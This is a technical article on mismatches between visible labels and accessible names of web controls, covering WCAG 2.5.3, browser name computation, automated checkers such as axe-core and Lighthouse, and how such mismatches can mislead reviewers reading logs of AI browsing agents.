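The browser adds CSS text to the name without inserting a space. If the style sheet contains "Cancel" with no space after it and uses a margin to separate the words, people see "Cancel plan" but the name is "Cancelplan". A reviewer can understand that name, but a program that searches the log for "Cancel plan" will not find it.

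Words in a background picture are a harder case. The browser sees a picture file and cannot get text from it, so the name has to come from elsewhere:

`<button class="cancel-picture" title="Pause plan"></button>`

This button's name is "Pause plan", from its `title` tooltip, even if the background picture shows "Cancel plan". Without the `title`, it would have no name. Neither the HTML nor the style sheet contains the visible words, so only a screenshot or the picture file can supply them.

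### Roles that the markup overrides

A later preview of W3C's *HTML Accessibility API Mappings* gives a `<button>` the role of button by default, a `<div>` the role "generic", and an `<a>` with an address in its `href` attribute the role of link. W3C's *ARIA in HTML* doesn't allow page authors to replace a role with one that conflicts with the element's strong native meaning.

An override can make the log more accurate. Some developers build buttons from a `<div>` and a script, and add the missing role:

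`<div role="button" onclick="cancelPlan()">Cancel plan</div>`

The tree contains a button called "Cancel plan", and a click on it cancels the plan. Without the role attribute, the element would be generic and have no name, and its text might appear in the snapshot as ordinary text. An agent that reads only the tree could then miss the button. If the agent clicked there anyway, the log would show a click on text, which a reviewer could mistake for a harmless misclick.

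In other cases the override hides what the control does:

`<a href="/plan/cancel" role="button">Cancel plan</a>`

Designers often make links look like buttons, and a developer may add `role="button"` to match. Clicking a "Cancel plan" link with this role only opens `/plan/cancel`, where the user may still have to confirm. The log shows a click on a button called "Cancel plan", so a reviewer could report a cancellation that never happened.

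A role can also determine whether an element has a name at all. Take this piece of text, which a script has made clickable:

`<span aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</span>`

A `<span>` cannot have a name by default, so under W3C's procedure its `aria-label`, "Pause plan", has no effect. If a developer later adds `role="button"` to help screen reader users, that old label becomes the element's name and misleads anyone who reads the log.

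### States that contradict the screen

Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A11yLTLNav*, present a program that operates websites by keyboard and checks how they respond. They based its checks on a catalogue of failures that earlier studies of blind and low-vision users had reported. Several of these failures involve states, including this contradiction in a native checkbox:

`<input type="checkbox" checked aria-checked="false">`

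A native checkbox can be ticked while its `aria-checked` attribute is set to `false`. ARIA's rules forbid that attribute on native checkboxes, as CodeShack's *The HTML aria-checked attribute* notes. If a page uses it anyway, the accessibility tree should still list the box as checked, because the native state takes precedence. Software that builds its log from the page's attributes instead of the tree may record the wrong state, so a reviewer should find out which source the log used.

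The `checked` attribute isn't reliable evidence either. In HTML it gives the box's initial state, and it can stay in the markup after the agent has unticked the box.

Custom checkboxes have no native state to correct the error. In this one, a style sheet draws the tick when the element has the class "ticked":

`<div role="checkbox" aria-checked="false" class="ticked">Renew automatically</div>`

A script that changes only an element's class causes the same error as in W3C's menu item example. Disability World lists this error among common failures, along with custom checkboxes that have no `aria-checked`. In a log format that marks only ticked boxes, a checkbox with either fault looks the same as one that is really unticked.

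Ge and colleagues also check drop-down options and sliders for contradictions of this kind. For example, a slider might be set to 6 months while its `aria-valuenow` is still 3. For all contradictions between ARIA and native states, their catalogue cites a single study, which recorded blind and low-vision people doing everyday tasks on websites. This suggests that researchers have rarely documented the problem, perhaps because few have looked for it.

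In another failure from the catalogue, clicking a heading opens a panel but leaves the heading's `aria-expanded` attribute at "false". An agent that reads only the tree may think its click failed and click again, which closes the panel. The log would then show repeated clicks on the same heading for no obvious reason, although the agent was responding sensibly to a wrong state.

In a test on 31 websites, 112 of the program's 309 reports concerned feedback and states, the largest category. This category also includes faults such as a form that gives no confirmation when submitted. An AI system built the websites as copies of real ones, so the figures don't show how common wrong states are on the live web.

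### Where browsers compute different names

Two browsers can give the same control slightly different names. ACT Rules' *Accessible Name*, an entry in a collection of accessibility test rules, lists several differences. Some browsers remove non-breaking spaces from the ends of a name, and others keep them. One popular browser treats spaces differently depending on whether the name comes from the contents, an `aria-label` or an `alt` attribute. Some browsers record a missing name as an empty string, and others record no value. These differences don't change what a reviewer understands from the log, but a program that compares names character by character could report differences that nobody can see.

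Spaces between words are less settled. A button might have its two words in separate elements:

`<button><span>Cancel</span><span>plan</span></button>`

The style sheet determines whether the pieces of text "Cancel" and "plan" appear side by side or on separate lines. Since January 2024, W3C's working group has been considering whether the browser should take that layout into account when it joins the pieces. Until the group decides, the name could reasonably be "Cancelplan" or "Cancel plan".

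An `aria-labelledby` attribute that points to an empty element can make a bigger difference. ACT Rules reads the procedure as telling the browser to stop there and return an empty name. Under the 2026 draft, the browser goes on to the next source if the reference produces no text. Consider this markup:

`<span id="title"></span>`
`<button aria-labelledby="title">Cancel plan</button>`

A browser that stops at the empty element gives the button no name, while one that continues names it "Cancel plan". A script may fill the element later, so the name can also depend on when the software took the snapshot.

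Browsers can also assign different roles to the same element. An `<a>` without an address has the generic role by default, but W3C lets browsers treat it as a link if the author has made it interactive, for example with a script that responds to clicks.

Logging software may compute names with its own code instead of asking the browser, so its version can matter as much as the browser's. A reviewer with a disputed name can test both the browser and the logging software. WPT's *Breakdown of AccName Name Computation files* describes shared browser tests that follow the steps of W3C's procedure, including a separate file for `aria-labelledby`. For text fields, russmaxdesign's *&lt;input&gt; where &lt;label&gt; should be accessible name* goes through the sources of the name one at a time, from `aria-labelledby` down to the placeholder. If the disputed markup is short, the simplest test is to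 put it on a blank page, open it with the same browser and logging software, and see which name appears.

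## Applying the WCAG label-in-name test

The account page's button reads "Cancel plan" but has the accessible name "Pause plan", so it fails WCAG success criterion 2.5.3, Label in Name. For controls whose labels include text or pictures of text, the criterion requires that "the name contains the text that is presented visually". It has been in WCAG since version 2.1 (2018), and W3C has worked out rules for many awkward cases. A reviewer can use these rules to decide whether a logged name really differs from a visible label.

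### Why the words have to match

A spoken command such as "move to Password" fails if the field's accessible name lacks the word "Password". W3C's *Technique F96* describes this failure with the example of a search button labeled "Go" whose accessible name is "Find in this site". Users can't tell from the button what to say instead of "Go".

The old name on the account page also works as a hidden voice command. A subscriber who remembers the earlier page and says "click Pause plan" would cancel the plan.

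A mismatch also affects people who look at a page while a screen reader speaks it, because they see one wording and hear another. According to W3C, the mismatch is even harder for people with cognitive disabilities. If they use speech input, they have to remember a command that differs from the visible label.

### Laws that require it

Accessibility laws usually refer to WCAG's Level AA, which includes every Level A criterion. WCAG 2.0 didn't contain Label in Name, so whether a law requires it depends on which version of WCAG the law refers to.

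In the European Union, the technical reference is EN 301 549, a standard for digital products and services. An organisation can use it to show that it complies with the Web Accessibility Directive, which covers public-sector websites and apps, or with the European Accessibility Act, which has covered a range of commercial products and services since 28 June 2025. The version in force uses WCAG 2.1. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) reports that a version based on WCAG 2.2 came out on 2 September 2026. It takes legal effect once the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which the Authority expects on 16 December 2026. Label in Name is in both versions of WCAG, so the change doesn't affect this test.

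In the United States, state and local governments will have to meet WCAG 2.1 AA. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline to 26 April 2027 for governments with a population of at least 50,000, and to 26 April 2028 for special districts and smaller governments. In late November, Nordqvist gave the same dates in *Web accessibility is becoming a buying requirement for US government software* (2026).

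Organisations that receive federal health funding have similar deadlines. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives those with 15 or more employees until 11 May 2027. Smaller organisations have until 10 May 2028, according to Feldesman's *HHS Extends Compliance Deadlines for Web and Mobile Accessibility Requirements* (2026). The standard is again WCAG 2.1 AA. Federal agencies are instead covered by Section 508, which uses WCAG 2.0, as a11ybot's *Accessibility Standards* notes. A federal website can therefore meet that standard without passing Label in Name.

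A site may fail the test even if an accessibility law covers it. Wilson (2026), in *EAA*, describes a French case in which the retailer Carrefour argued that 71% conformance with the national accessibility standard was enough. In mid-2026 the court disagreed and gave the company six months to fix its website and app. A large company can work on accessibility for years and still have a site with many faults.

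### Deciding which text is the label

A reviewer first has to decide which words on the screen are the label. W3C recommends counting only the text inside the control or right next to it. Headings, instructions and group labels normally don't count, even when a person needs them to understand the control. If reviewers could choose more distant text, they would often disagree about the label, and speech-input users couldn't predict which words would work.

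W3C's *Technique G211* gives the example of the question "Call me when balance exceeds $10,000?" with two radio buttons, "Yes" and "No". The labels don't include the question because it would be unclear whether it came before or after the answer, and the order can change the meaning. A screen reader user who heard "No, call me when balance exceeds $10,000" could take it as a request for a call. The short names pass the test, but a logged click on "No" doesn't identify the question.

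Other text can be closer to a field than its label is. In another W3C example, a password field's label is "New password", in large bold type above the field, even though a line of smaller text about password requirements comes between them.

Label in Name doesn't apply to controls that have no visible label, which may include some of the controls in a group. A row of five radio buttons for rating a meal might have "Hated it" beside the first, "Loved it" beside the last and nothing beside the other three. In W3C's markup, those three get the names "Disliked", "So-so" and "Liked" from their `title` attributes. If an agent chooses the middle button, the log will contain "So-so", which a person would see only as a tooltip.

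The label depends on what people see, not on what the accessibility tree contains. W3C's *Visible label is part of accessible name*, a proposed test rule, gives the example of a link that reads "Download gizmo specification". The word "gizmo" has `aria-hidden` set but is still visible, so the accessible name "Download specification" fails. In another example, "gizmo" is hidden from view, so it isn't part of the label and the same name passes.

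### Checking that the name contains the label

The reviewer then gets the computed name from the log or the browser's developer tools and compares it with the label. Under W3C's procedure for F96, a control fails if its name neither matches the label exactly nor contains the label's text. The "Go" button fails both checks, as does a submit button that reads "search" but gets the name "Find in this site" from a hidden element through `aria-labelledby`.

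W3C's *Technique F111* covers controls with a visible label and no name. In one of its examples, the author has tried to connect the words "Enter name" to a text field and mistyped the id:

`<p id="nameEntry">Enter name</p>`
`<input type="text" aria-labelledby="name-entry">`

No element has the id `name-entry`, so the field has no accessible name. It fails Label in Name and criterion 4.1.2. It also fails criterion 1.3.1, which requires that software can detect relationships that people see on the page.

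An audit that reports only "fails 2.5.3" doesn't tell a reviewer whether to expect a mismatch or a missing name in the log.

### Rules for hard cases

The criterion is one sentence, and W3C's rules for difficult cases are in supporting documents that W3C can revise separately. The Department of Justice objects to this arrangement because its 2024 rule refers to a fixed copy of WCAG 2.1 that links to pages that can change without notice. A public body may therefore not know what compliance requires. If a verdict depends on one of W3C's rules for difficult cases, the reviewer should record which version of the page they used.

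Differences in capitals and most punctuation don't affect the result, because people don't normally speak them. A field with the label "First Name:" can have the name "first name", and a button that reads "Next…" can have the name "Next". W3C still recommends matching capitals where they mark an abbreviation, since the difference may matter to screen reader users.

An author may leave text in parentheses out of the name. For example, "Date (YYYY-MM-DD)" can become "Date" if software can get the required format another way, such as from the description. The proposed W3C rule removes parenthetical text before comparing the two strings, but according to its notes, this can lose important information. The links "Dune (1984 film)" and "Dune (2021 film)" differ only inside the parentheses. The notes also cover other uses of parentheses, which can indicate two alternatives in German and which writers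 often use as quotation marks in Arabic.

The exception for text in parentheses matters on the account page. A button that reads "Cancel plan (no refund)" can pass the test with the accessible name "Cancel plan". A log without accessible descriptions then won't show the refund warning, which an agent with a screenshot would have seen.

Characters used as symbols don't count as a visible label. Text editors often have a "B" button for bold and an "ABC" button for spell checking, and W3C advises naming these after their function. The same applies to a ">" that means "next" or an "X" that closes a window. Some icon fonts also display whole words as pictures. In one W3C example, the markup contains the word "search" but people see a magnifying glass, so the name can be "Find". A reviewer who has the page source but no screenshot could mistake "search" for a visible label and report a mismatch.

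Mathematical expressions count as labels, and the accessible name should keep them as written. If a button reads "11×3=33", the name "11 times 3 equals 33" fails under the proposed rule. W3C explains that people can speak the same formula in several ways, so spelling out one may block the others. Authors should also use the real multiplication sign, because speech software may not recognise an "x" or an asterisk as "times".

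The proposed W3C rule also compares numbers literally. A link that reads "2021" fails if its name is "20 21", and so does a telephone number whose name has spaces between all the digits. The rule doesn't cover abbreviations, although the criterion may still apply to them. If a button reads "Acct" and its name is "Account", the reviewer has to apply the criterion's own wording, and on a literal reading the name doesn't contain the label.

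W3C advises against using a placeholder, the hint inside a text field, as the field's label. But if there is no other text nearby, someone using speech input will probably try the placeholder's words, so they may count as the label for this test. A search field with only the placeholder "Search orders" could fail if its `aria-label` is "Find an order".

The proposed rule compares whole words, so a link can fail even when its name contains all the label's letters in a row. In one of the rule's examples, a link labeled "Discover It" fails because its name is "Discover Italy".

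### Changed word order and words in between

W3C hasn't fully settled whether a name fails the criterion if it contains all the label's words but rearranges them or puts other words between them. W3C's page on the criterion lists both cases as failures, but only as "potential future" techniques, with no published description or test for either.

Other W3C documents support failing such names now. F96 refers to the exact string of the visible label, and "Cancel my plan" doesn't contain the string "Cancel plan". Under the proposed W3C rule, a button that reads "Download specification" fails if its name is "Download the specification" or has the label's words in a different order. Any failure under the rule counts as a failure of the criterion.

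*Technique G208* is less clear. The test is whether the name has the same letters in the same order as the label, and "Download the specification" arguably does, despite the extra "the". But W3C also writes in G208 that the label has to occur "in its entirety" and "intact", which favours the stricter reading. A reviewer can reasonably report a probable failure, as long as the report mentions that W3C has published no specific technique for these cases.

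The table applies the rules to the account page and a few other controls.

| Visible label | Accessible name | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel plan | Pause plan | Fails | The name lacks "Cancel" |
| Cancel plan… | cancel plan | Passes | Capitals and punctuation don't count |
| Cancel plan | Cancel plan change | Passes | The name contains the whole label |
| Cancel plan (no refund) | Cancel plan | Passes | Authors may omit text in parentheses |
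| End plan | Cancel plan | Fails | The name has a synonym in place of "End" |
| Cancel plan | Cancel my plan | Probably fails | A word interrupts the label |
| Monthly plan | Plan monthly | Probably fails | The words are in a different order |
| X (closes a message) | Dismiss | Doesn't apply | The letter is a symbol |
| 12×5=60 | 12 times 5 equals 60 | Fails | The name should keep the formula |
| Search orders (placeholder, no other text nearby) | Find an order | Probably fails | The placeholder may count as the label |
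| An arrow with no text | Next page | Doesn't apply | There is no visible text |
| Work email | None | Fails | The control has a label but no name |

### What a pass means for a log

Suppose the last button in a shop's free-trial signup reads "Continue" but has the accessible name "Continue and subscribe". The button passes the test because a speech user can activate it by saying "click Continue". The log records a click on "Continue and subscribe", so a reviewer could conclude that the agent knowingly bought a subscription, even if the agent worked from a screenshot and saw only "Continue".

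If the visible label were "Continue and subscribe" and the accessible name were "Continue", the button would fail because its name wouldn't contain the whole label. The criterion allows an author to add words to the name, as long as it still contains the label's text.

A pass is less useful to a reviewer than to a speech user. The speech user can see the label and needs it to lead to the right control, but the reviewer has to work back from the name to the label, which the test doesn't make possible. Suppose an auditor has confirmed that every control on the account page passes, and the log records a click on "Cancel plan change". Even on the strict reading, the label could be any of the three words alone, "Cancel plan", "plan change" or the whole name. If the site follows W3C's advice to put the label first, it could still be "Cancel", "Cancel plan" or "Cancel plan change", which describe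 different actions. The label may also have had text in parentheses that the name omits.

Some names that fail the test still describe accurately what happened. "Find in this site" is a more informative name for a search button than its visible label, "Go". A log that records "Cancel plan" for a button labelled "End plan" is also accurate. These names fail because the command may not work when a speech user says the visible label. That is a serious problem for the user, but it doesn't make the log wrong. A reviewer who dismissed every log entry with a failing name would discard sound evidence.

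Label in Name doesn't apply to icon buttons with no visible words for a speech user to say, so it can't catch a wrong name on them. If an email program's bin icon deletes messages but has the accessible name "Archive", the log shows the agent archiving messages that it actually deleted. In one of the proposed rule's examples, an "X" button passes with the name "anything". W3C notes that such a button would still have to meet a separate criterion, 1.1.1, which requires suitable text alternatives for non-text content. A reviewer has to compare an icon button's name with its picture and with what the click did.

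Roles are outside the test too, so the "Cancel plan" link that had the role of a button would pass.

An audit's count of Label in Name failures is therefore a poor estimate of how many log entries would mislead a reviewer. It includes the search button that reads "Go", even though its log entry is clear, and leaves out "Continue and subscribe" and the bin named "Archive", whose entries could mislead.

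## Finding mismatches automatically

A page can have hundreds of controls, too many to check by hand. A program can compute each control's accessible name, collect its visible text and test whether the name contains that text. One such check is the `label-content-name-mismatch` rule in axe-core, Deque's accessibility testing engine. The rule is off by default, so a clean axe-core report is usually no evidence that a page's names match its labels.

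### The axe-core rule, step by step

Deque University's *Elements must have their visible text as part of their accessible name* covers elements that meet three conditions. The element must have a role that can take a name from its contents, such as button, link, checkbox or tab. It must also contain visible text and have an `aria-label` or `aria-labelledby` attribute. The element passes if its name contains all of its visible text, ignoring capitalization and spaces at the beginning or end.

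In simplified form, the program works like this:

```
check(element):
    if the role is not on the rule's list: skip
    if there is no aria-label or aria-labelledby: skip
    label = visible_text(element)
    if label is empty: skip
    name = the element's computed accessible name
    if simplify(name) contains simplify(label): pass
    otherwise: fail

visible_text(element):
    result = ""
    for each child of element:
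        if child is text and element is visible: add the text
        if child is an element: add visible_text(child)
    return result, with its spaces tidied

simplify(text):
    return text in lower case, without outer spaces
    or most punctuation
```

The `visible_text` part follows a function in version 4.2.4 of axe-core, and later versions may differ in detail. The table shows the check applied to the account page's button and two of Deque's examples.

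| Markup | Simplified label | Simplified name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<button aria-label="Pause plan">Cancel plan</button>` | cancel plan | pause plan | Fail |
| `<button aria-label="Next Page in the list">Next Page</button>` | next page | next page in the list | Pass |
| `<button aria-label="the full">The full label</button>` | the full label | the full | Fail |

The last button fails because its label contains its name, and the rule requires the reverse.

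The function in version 4.2.4 joins pieces of text without adding spaces. If "Cancel" and "plan" are in separate elements and only the style sheet puts a gap between them, the program reads "Cancelplan". It can then report a mismatch with the name "Cancel plan", although a person sees "Cancel plan" on the screen.

### How W3C's and Siteimprove's rules differ

W3C's proposed test rule covers the same roles as axe-core's, apart from search boxes, and also requires one of the two ARIA attributes. But it compares lists of words instead of strings of characters:

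1. Remove parentheses and everything between them.
2. Convert the text to a standard form, so that capitals and different encodings of the same character don't matter.
3. Put a space in place of every character that isn't a letter or digit, and of any letter that serves as a symbol, such as the "X" on a close button.
4. Split the text into words.
5. Check whether the label's words occur in the name one after another, in the same order.

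For example, the label "Cancel plan (no refund)" becomes the list "cancel", "plan". Those two words occur in a row in the name "Cancel plan now" but not in "Cancel my plan".

Some of the rule's stranger results come from splitting text into words. A link that reads "justice" fails if its name is "just ice", because the label is one word and the name is two. The telephone number "123.555.0123" becomes three words at step 3, while a name with spaces between the digits becomes ten, so they don't match either.

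Two of the steps are hard to automate. W3C acknowledges that deciding whether a character is a symbol often takes human judgement. Splitting text into words at spaces works for English but not for Thai, Chinese or Japanese, where finding the words requires knowledge of the language.

The rules also treat hyphens differently. In *label-content-name-mismatch should not treat hyphenated labels as matching non-hyphenated content*, dbjorge reported on GitHub that axe-core passed a link that read "nonstandard" and had the name "non-standard". Under W3C's rule at the time, the link should have failed. The current version of the rule doesn't apply when the label and name spell or hyphenate a word differently, so a person has to judge such cases under the criterion itself.

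In a preview of its test results, W3C rates axe-core's rule as consistent with its own. Those results come from a pre-release version of axe-core with the experimental rules turned on. These rules are off by default.

Siteimprove, which makes website-checking software, describes its rule R14 in the help page *Accessibility rule*. The rule requires the accessible name to include the full visible label and covers "all the widgets that can be labeled". The page mentions no condition about ARIA attributes and refers readers to the documentation of Alfa, Siteimprove's open-source testing engine, for technical details. A reviewer who gets different results from R14 and axe-core should check that documentation before deciding that one of them is wrong.

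### Default scans and Lighthouse

Deque classes its rule as experimental. According to Deque University's *List of Axe HTML 4.12 rules*, the company is still testing and developing experimental rules, and axe-core doesn't run them by default. It does run the rules that look for missing names on buttons, links and form fields. A default scan will therefore report a button with no name, but not a button labelled "Cancel plan" whose accessible name is "Pause plan".

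The same list is probably out of date where it describes axe's browser extensions as running experimental rules. In issue 4381 on axe-core's GitHub, a user reported that the extension found no problems on a test page where three elements should have failed the rule. A maintainer replied that the DevTools extension leaves experimental rules off by default. The documentation had been correct for an older extension, axe Coconut. When the maintainer turned on experimental rules, the user's example produced three violations, so the cause was the setting and not a fault in the rule. Users of the paid Pro version can change this setting.

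Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, uses axe-core for its accessibility checks. The configuration file for Lighthouse 13.3.0 includes the mismatch rule, but puts it in a group that the report doesn't display and gives it a weight of 0, so a page can get a perfect accessibility score even if every button has a mismatch.

Chrome for Developers' *Lighthouse accessibility score* instead gives the rule a weight of 7. The configuration file is better evidence for version 13.3.0, because it sets the weights the program uses. The rule is still in that version but hidden, although the web developer Corina writes in *Testing for SC 2.5.3 Label in Name with Playwright* that Lighthouse removed it. Its result may be in the raw output, so a reviewer who has that output can search it for `label-content-name-mismatch`.

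The same version of Lighthouse has a category called "Agentic Browsing", which Google is still developing. The category includes an audit of the accessibility tree but doesn't list the mismatch rule.

Some of axe-core's default rules catch causes of wrong names. One flags duplicate ids in labels and ARIA attributes for human review, so it would flag the id "plan", which two subscription headings share. Another flags fields with more than one label, such as the one named "Email Phone".

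### Mismatches that the rules miss

The axe-core and W3C rules compare a name only with text inside the element. The label of a text field is usually outside it, and the text inside is the field's value. If a field has "E-mail" beside it and the `aria-label` "Phone", neither rule reports a failure. The rules also skip native checkboxes with text beside them, such as the two named "Toggle Todo" in Playwright's to-do list. A reviewer can catch some of these mismatches with a small script that compares each field's computed name with the text of its linked `<label>`.

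The condition about ARIA attributes also makes both rules miss some mismatches. They skip the "Cancel plan" button that gets the name "Pause plan" from an `aria-label` on a `<span>` inside it, because the attribute isn't on the button itself. They also skip a button with the same mismatch if its name comes from transparent text behind a picture.

W3C warns that an element with an image of text can pass its rule and still fail Label in Name, because the rule doesn't check text in images. Text added by a style sheet can cause a similar error. Suppose the button whose style sheet adds "Cancel" before "plan" also has the `aria-label` "Pause plan". A program that reads only the HTML text finds "plan" in the name and passes the button, even though the visible label is "Cancel plan".

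W3C treats a pass under its rule only as a reason for further testing, so even a page with no failures needs other checks.

### False alarms

A program can also report a mismatch where people would see none, because the text in the markup differs from what is on the screen.

| Case | Text in the markup | Accessible name | On the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon font | search | Find | A magnifying glass |
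| Symbol | X | Dismiss | A close button |
| Visually hidden word | Download gizmo specification | Download specification | Download specification |
| Order changed by the style sheet | plan Cancel | Cancel plan | Cancel plan |

Axe-core's release notes mention better handling of characters used as symbols for closing a window or formatting text. How well a program handles hidden words depends largely on how it collects the text. The word "gizmo" in the table is unreadable because it is in an area one pixel high. W3C notes that the browser's `innerText` property still includes it, so a script that relies on `innerText` will report a false mismatch. W3C's rule assumes that the style sheet doesn't change the order of the text.

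When an accessible name is a translation or synonym of the visible label, a check reports a mismatch that is correct under WCAG but of little use to a reviewer. A check of the translated account page will fail the "Cancel plan" button because its `aria-label` is still in Spanish, although the log entry is accurate. Accessibility Insights' *An element's visible text must be included in its accessible name* gives the example of a link that reads "Shop now" and has the name "Shop our complete line of children's outerwear." The link fails, but in a log its name describes the click better than the visible label would.

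Homemade checks can also be wrong. Corina's Playwright script collects elements with an `aria-label` and compares the first three words of the visible label with the first three words of the name. It would fail a "Cancel plan" button named "Cancel plan change", which meets the criterion, because it compares two words with three. It would pass a "Cancel my magazine subscription" button named "Cancel my magazine reminders" because the two differ only in the fourth word.

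Corina's later version compares only as many words as the shorter text has. This fixes the first error, but a button that reads "Cancel plan" can now pass with the name "Cancel". The script also passes any control with an empty name, so a reviewer has to check for missing names separately.

### Reading the label from a screenshot

A program can take the label from a screenshot instead of the markup. It looks up the element's position in the snapshot, crops the screenshot to that area and extracts the text with optical character recognition (OCR). It then compares this text with the accessible name.

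OCR can read words that the markup doesn't contain, such as those in a background picture, and it leaves out hidden text, which isn't in the image. On the account page, it could find "Cancel plan" even if the button were a picture with the accessible name "Pause plan".

There seem to be no published measurements of how accurately OCR finds mismatches between names and labels. Small print is an obvious source of error. If OCR reads "Cancel" as "Cance1", an exact comparison raises a false alarm. A program that tolerates one wrong character avoids this, but it would also accept "Pause for 3 months" as a match for "Pause for 6 months".

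The program also has to crop the screenshot to the right area. A text field's area doesn't include the label beside it, and a wider area may include a neighbouring control's label. If another window covers a button, OCR will read that window's text.

A vision model, which can answer questions about an image, may be able to find the label beside a field and recognise a magnifying glass as a search icon, but it can also report words that aren't there. A reviewer should ask the model to read the label before showing it the accessible name, since the name could influence the answer. Comparing the label with the name can't establish what a click did. A button that cancels a plan would pass the check if it were called "Pause plan" both on the screen and in the tree.

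### Asking a language model about meaning

A check that compares words flags a harmless synonym, such as "End plan" for "Cancel plan", but accepts a misleading addition, such as "Cancel plan change". A language model can compare the meanings instead.

*AccessGuru* (Fathallah, Hernández and Staab, 2025) describes a system that combines axe with a language model, GPT-4o. The model gets the page's HTML, a full-page screenshot and a list of problems to look for, such as buttons whose labels don't reflect their action and form labels that don't describe what to enter. It returns the type of each problem and the HTML of the affected element. The program then discards any finding whose HTML isn't on the page, which removes invented elements but not wrong judgements about real ones.

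These problems overlap with Label in Name failures but aren't the same. AccessGuru could in principle report a button that cancels the plan even though its visible label and accessible name both read "Pause plan". The model would need a clue to the action, such as `onclick="cancelPlan()"` in the HTML. If the button's code is in a separate script, the HTML and screenshot may contain no such clue.

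On 16 web pages, AccessGuru reported 104 problems of meaning, where an earlier dataset for the same pages had none. Fathallah and colleagues checked the reported problems by hand but had no complete list of the real problems on each page, so they don't give the number of problems the system missed or the share of its reports that were right. They also observed that the model sometimes reported violations that didn't exist or picked the wrong element, especially on long pages. A single screenshot also doesn't show closed menus or pop-ups.

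The paper's more impressive figures measure repairs, not how reliably the system finds mismatches. Two human annotators judged that the system, using GPT-4, fixed 53 of 55 problems of meaning. The 84% in the abstract is the average fall in violation scores after repairs.

The repairs suggest where the model is weak. Fathallah and colleagues compared its wording with that of three developers, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. It scored 0.83 for button labels, but only 0.70 for form labels and 0.68 for link text. The lower scores, they explain, came about because the model sometimes failed to connect a label with its field and couldn't open the files that links led to. Each score is based on at most 11 cases. Newer models than GPT-4o may do better, but that would have to be tested. Until then, a reviewer can use such a model to find buttons worth checking, but shouldn't report a mismatch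 based only on the model's output.

### Which checks work on a stored record

Many reviews start after the session ends, when the live page may have changed or be behind a login. The table lists what each check needs.

| Check | Needed from the session | Works without the live page? |
|---|---|---|
| Name against text after the colon | Snapshot from before the click | Yes |
| axe-core or W3C's rule | The page with its styles and script changes | Only with a full saved copy |
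| OCR or a vision model | Screenshot and element positions from the same moment | Yes |
| Language-model check of meaning | Page source and a screenshot | Yes, but without the code behind each button |

Checking snapshots takes the least work. A program can apply W3C's word comparison to the text before and after the colon on each button or link line. If the snapshot keeps the visible text, this can find the nested `<span>` that axe-core skips, but it can't find visible words that are missing from the tree.

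Axe-core needs the page's style sheets to work out which text is visible. If the record has the final DOM and all the style sheets, a reviewer can open the saved page in a browser and run axe-core there. Logging software could avoid this step by running the axe-core rule during the session, just before each click, and storing the result.

If only the live page is available, the reviewer has to reproduce the session's state, including the account, the language and any steps that change a button's text. A failure on the live page suggests the name was also wrong during the session. A pass is weaker evidence, because the site's owner may have corrected the `aria-label` since then.

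## How often names and labels differ

In *State of Ecommerce Accessibility 2026*, Davies (2026) scanned 59,400 product pages from online shops and found that 28% had at least one button, link or field whose name for assistive technology differed from its visible label. This measures mismatches directly, but per page. A reviewer with one log entry needs the rate per control, and neither Davies nor the larger web surveys give a representative one. The larger surveys do measure how often a control has no name at all.

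### A count on shop pages

The pages came from online stores among the world's top million websites, with 39,976 pages built on Shopify and 19,424 on WooCommerce. Davies scanned them between 29 July and 4 August 2026 with Lighthouse 13.4.1, using its mobile setting, and axe-core 4.12.1. The 28% amounts to about 16,600 pages, each counted once however many mismatches it had.

In the same scan, 53% of pages had a link without a useful name, nearly twice the share that had a mismatch on a control of any kind.

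Davies says the fault can stop voice users from activating a control by saying the words they see. That description fits axe-core's mismatch rule, which Lighthouse includes but doesn't display in its report. If the 28% figure comes from this rule, it includes some harmless mismatches and leaves out most text fields, so the share of pages that could mislead a reviewer might be lower or higher.

The scan also tested public pages such as product pages, while agents do their riskiest work on pages such as accounts and checkouts, which usually come later in a session. Mobile layouts often replace words with icons, so a desktop page may have more visible labels that a name could contradict. A scan of a freshly loaded page can't detect names that go out of date after a click.

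Shops may be worse than other sites. The WebAIM Million (WebAIM, 2025), a yearly scan of the home pages of the top million websites, found an average of 51 accessibility errors per page. Pages built with the shop platforms Shopify and WooCommerce averaged 69.6 and 75.6, while government pages averaged 37.2. Most of these errors have nothing to do with names (low-contrast text is by far the most common), so a reviewer can't scale the 28% down by the same ratio for a government site. But the differences are a reason to doubt that 28% holds for the whole web.

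In Davies's scan, 69% of product pages from stores in the top 100,000 had an accessibility failure with axe-core's highest severity rating, compared with 63% of those from the least popular group. Those failures are of many kinds, but the result gives no reason to trust the names on popular stores' pages more.

### Why there are so few counts

Mismatches are harder to find in published surveys than missing names, partly because axe-core's rule for them was off by default for years. It is now on by default. *Find Label in Name issues in every scan with Axe-core 4.14.0* (Fiers, 22 October 2026) states that a scan with this version gives a result for any control whose accessible name doesn't contain its visible label. Surveys that use the new version could soon supply more counts.

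HTTP Archive crawls 17 million websites a month and runs Lighthouse on the pages it visits. Its public dashboard, *Accessibility*, charts the share of pages that pass the checks for missing names on buttons, links and form fields, but has no chart for mismatches. *Top 1,000*, a version for the most popular sites, tracks the same checks. If the raw Lighthouse results include the hidden mismatch rule, someone could calculate a mismatch rate for a much broader sample than Davies's.

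Human testers could find mismatches that the rule misses, such as those involving words in pictures. But an audit that lists only the failed criteria would give the share of sites with failures, not the share of controls. It would also count missing names together with mismatches.

### Where buttons and form inputs get their names

HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), a chapter of the yearly Web Almanac report, has the same title as the dashboard. Unlike the dashboard, it breaks down buttons and form inputs by the source of their accessible names. The percentages in this table are shares of controls.

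| | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons that take their name from `aria-label` | 28% | 29% |
| Buttons with no name | 9% | 11% |
| Inputs that take their name from `<label>` | 34% | 35% |
| Inputs that take their name from a placeholder | 24% | 25% |
| Inputs with no name | 25% | 25% |

The first row gives the share of buttons where an author's attribute overrides any text the button contains. This is not a mismatch rate, because the attribute may repeat that text exactly, or there may be no text to override, as on a menu button that shows only three lines and is named "Menu". To get closer to a mismatch rate, HTTP Archive would have to compare the `aria-label` with the visible words on buttons that have both.

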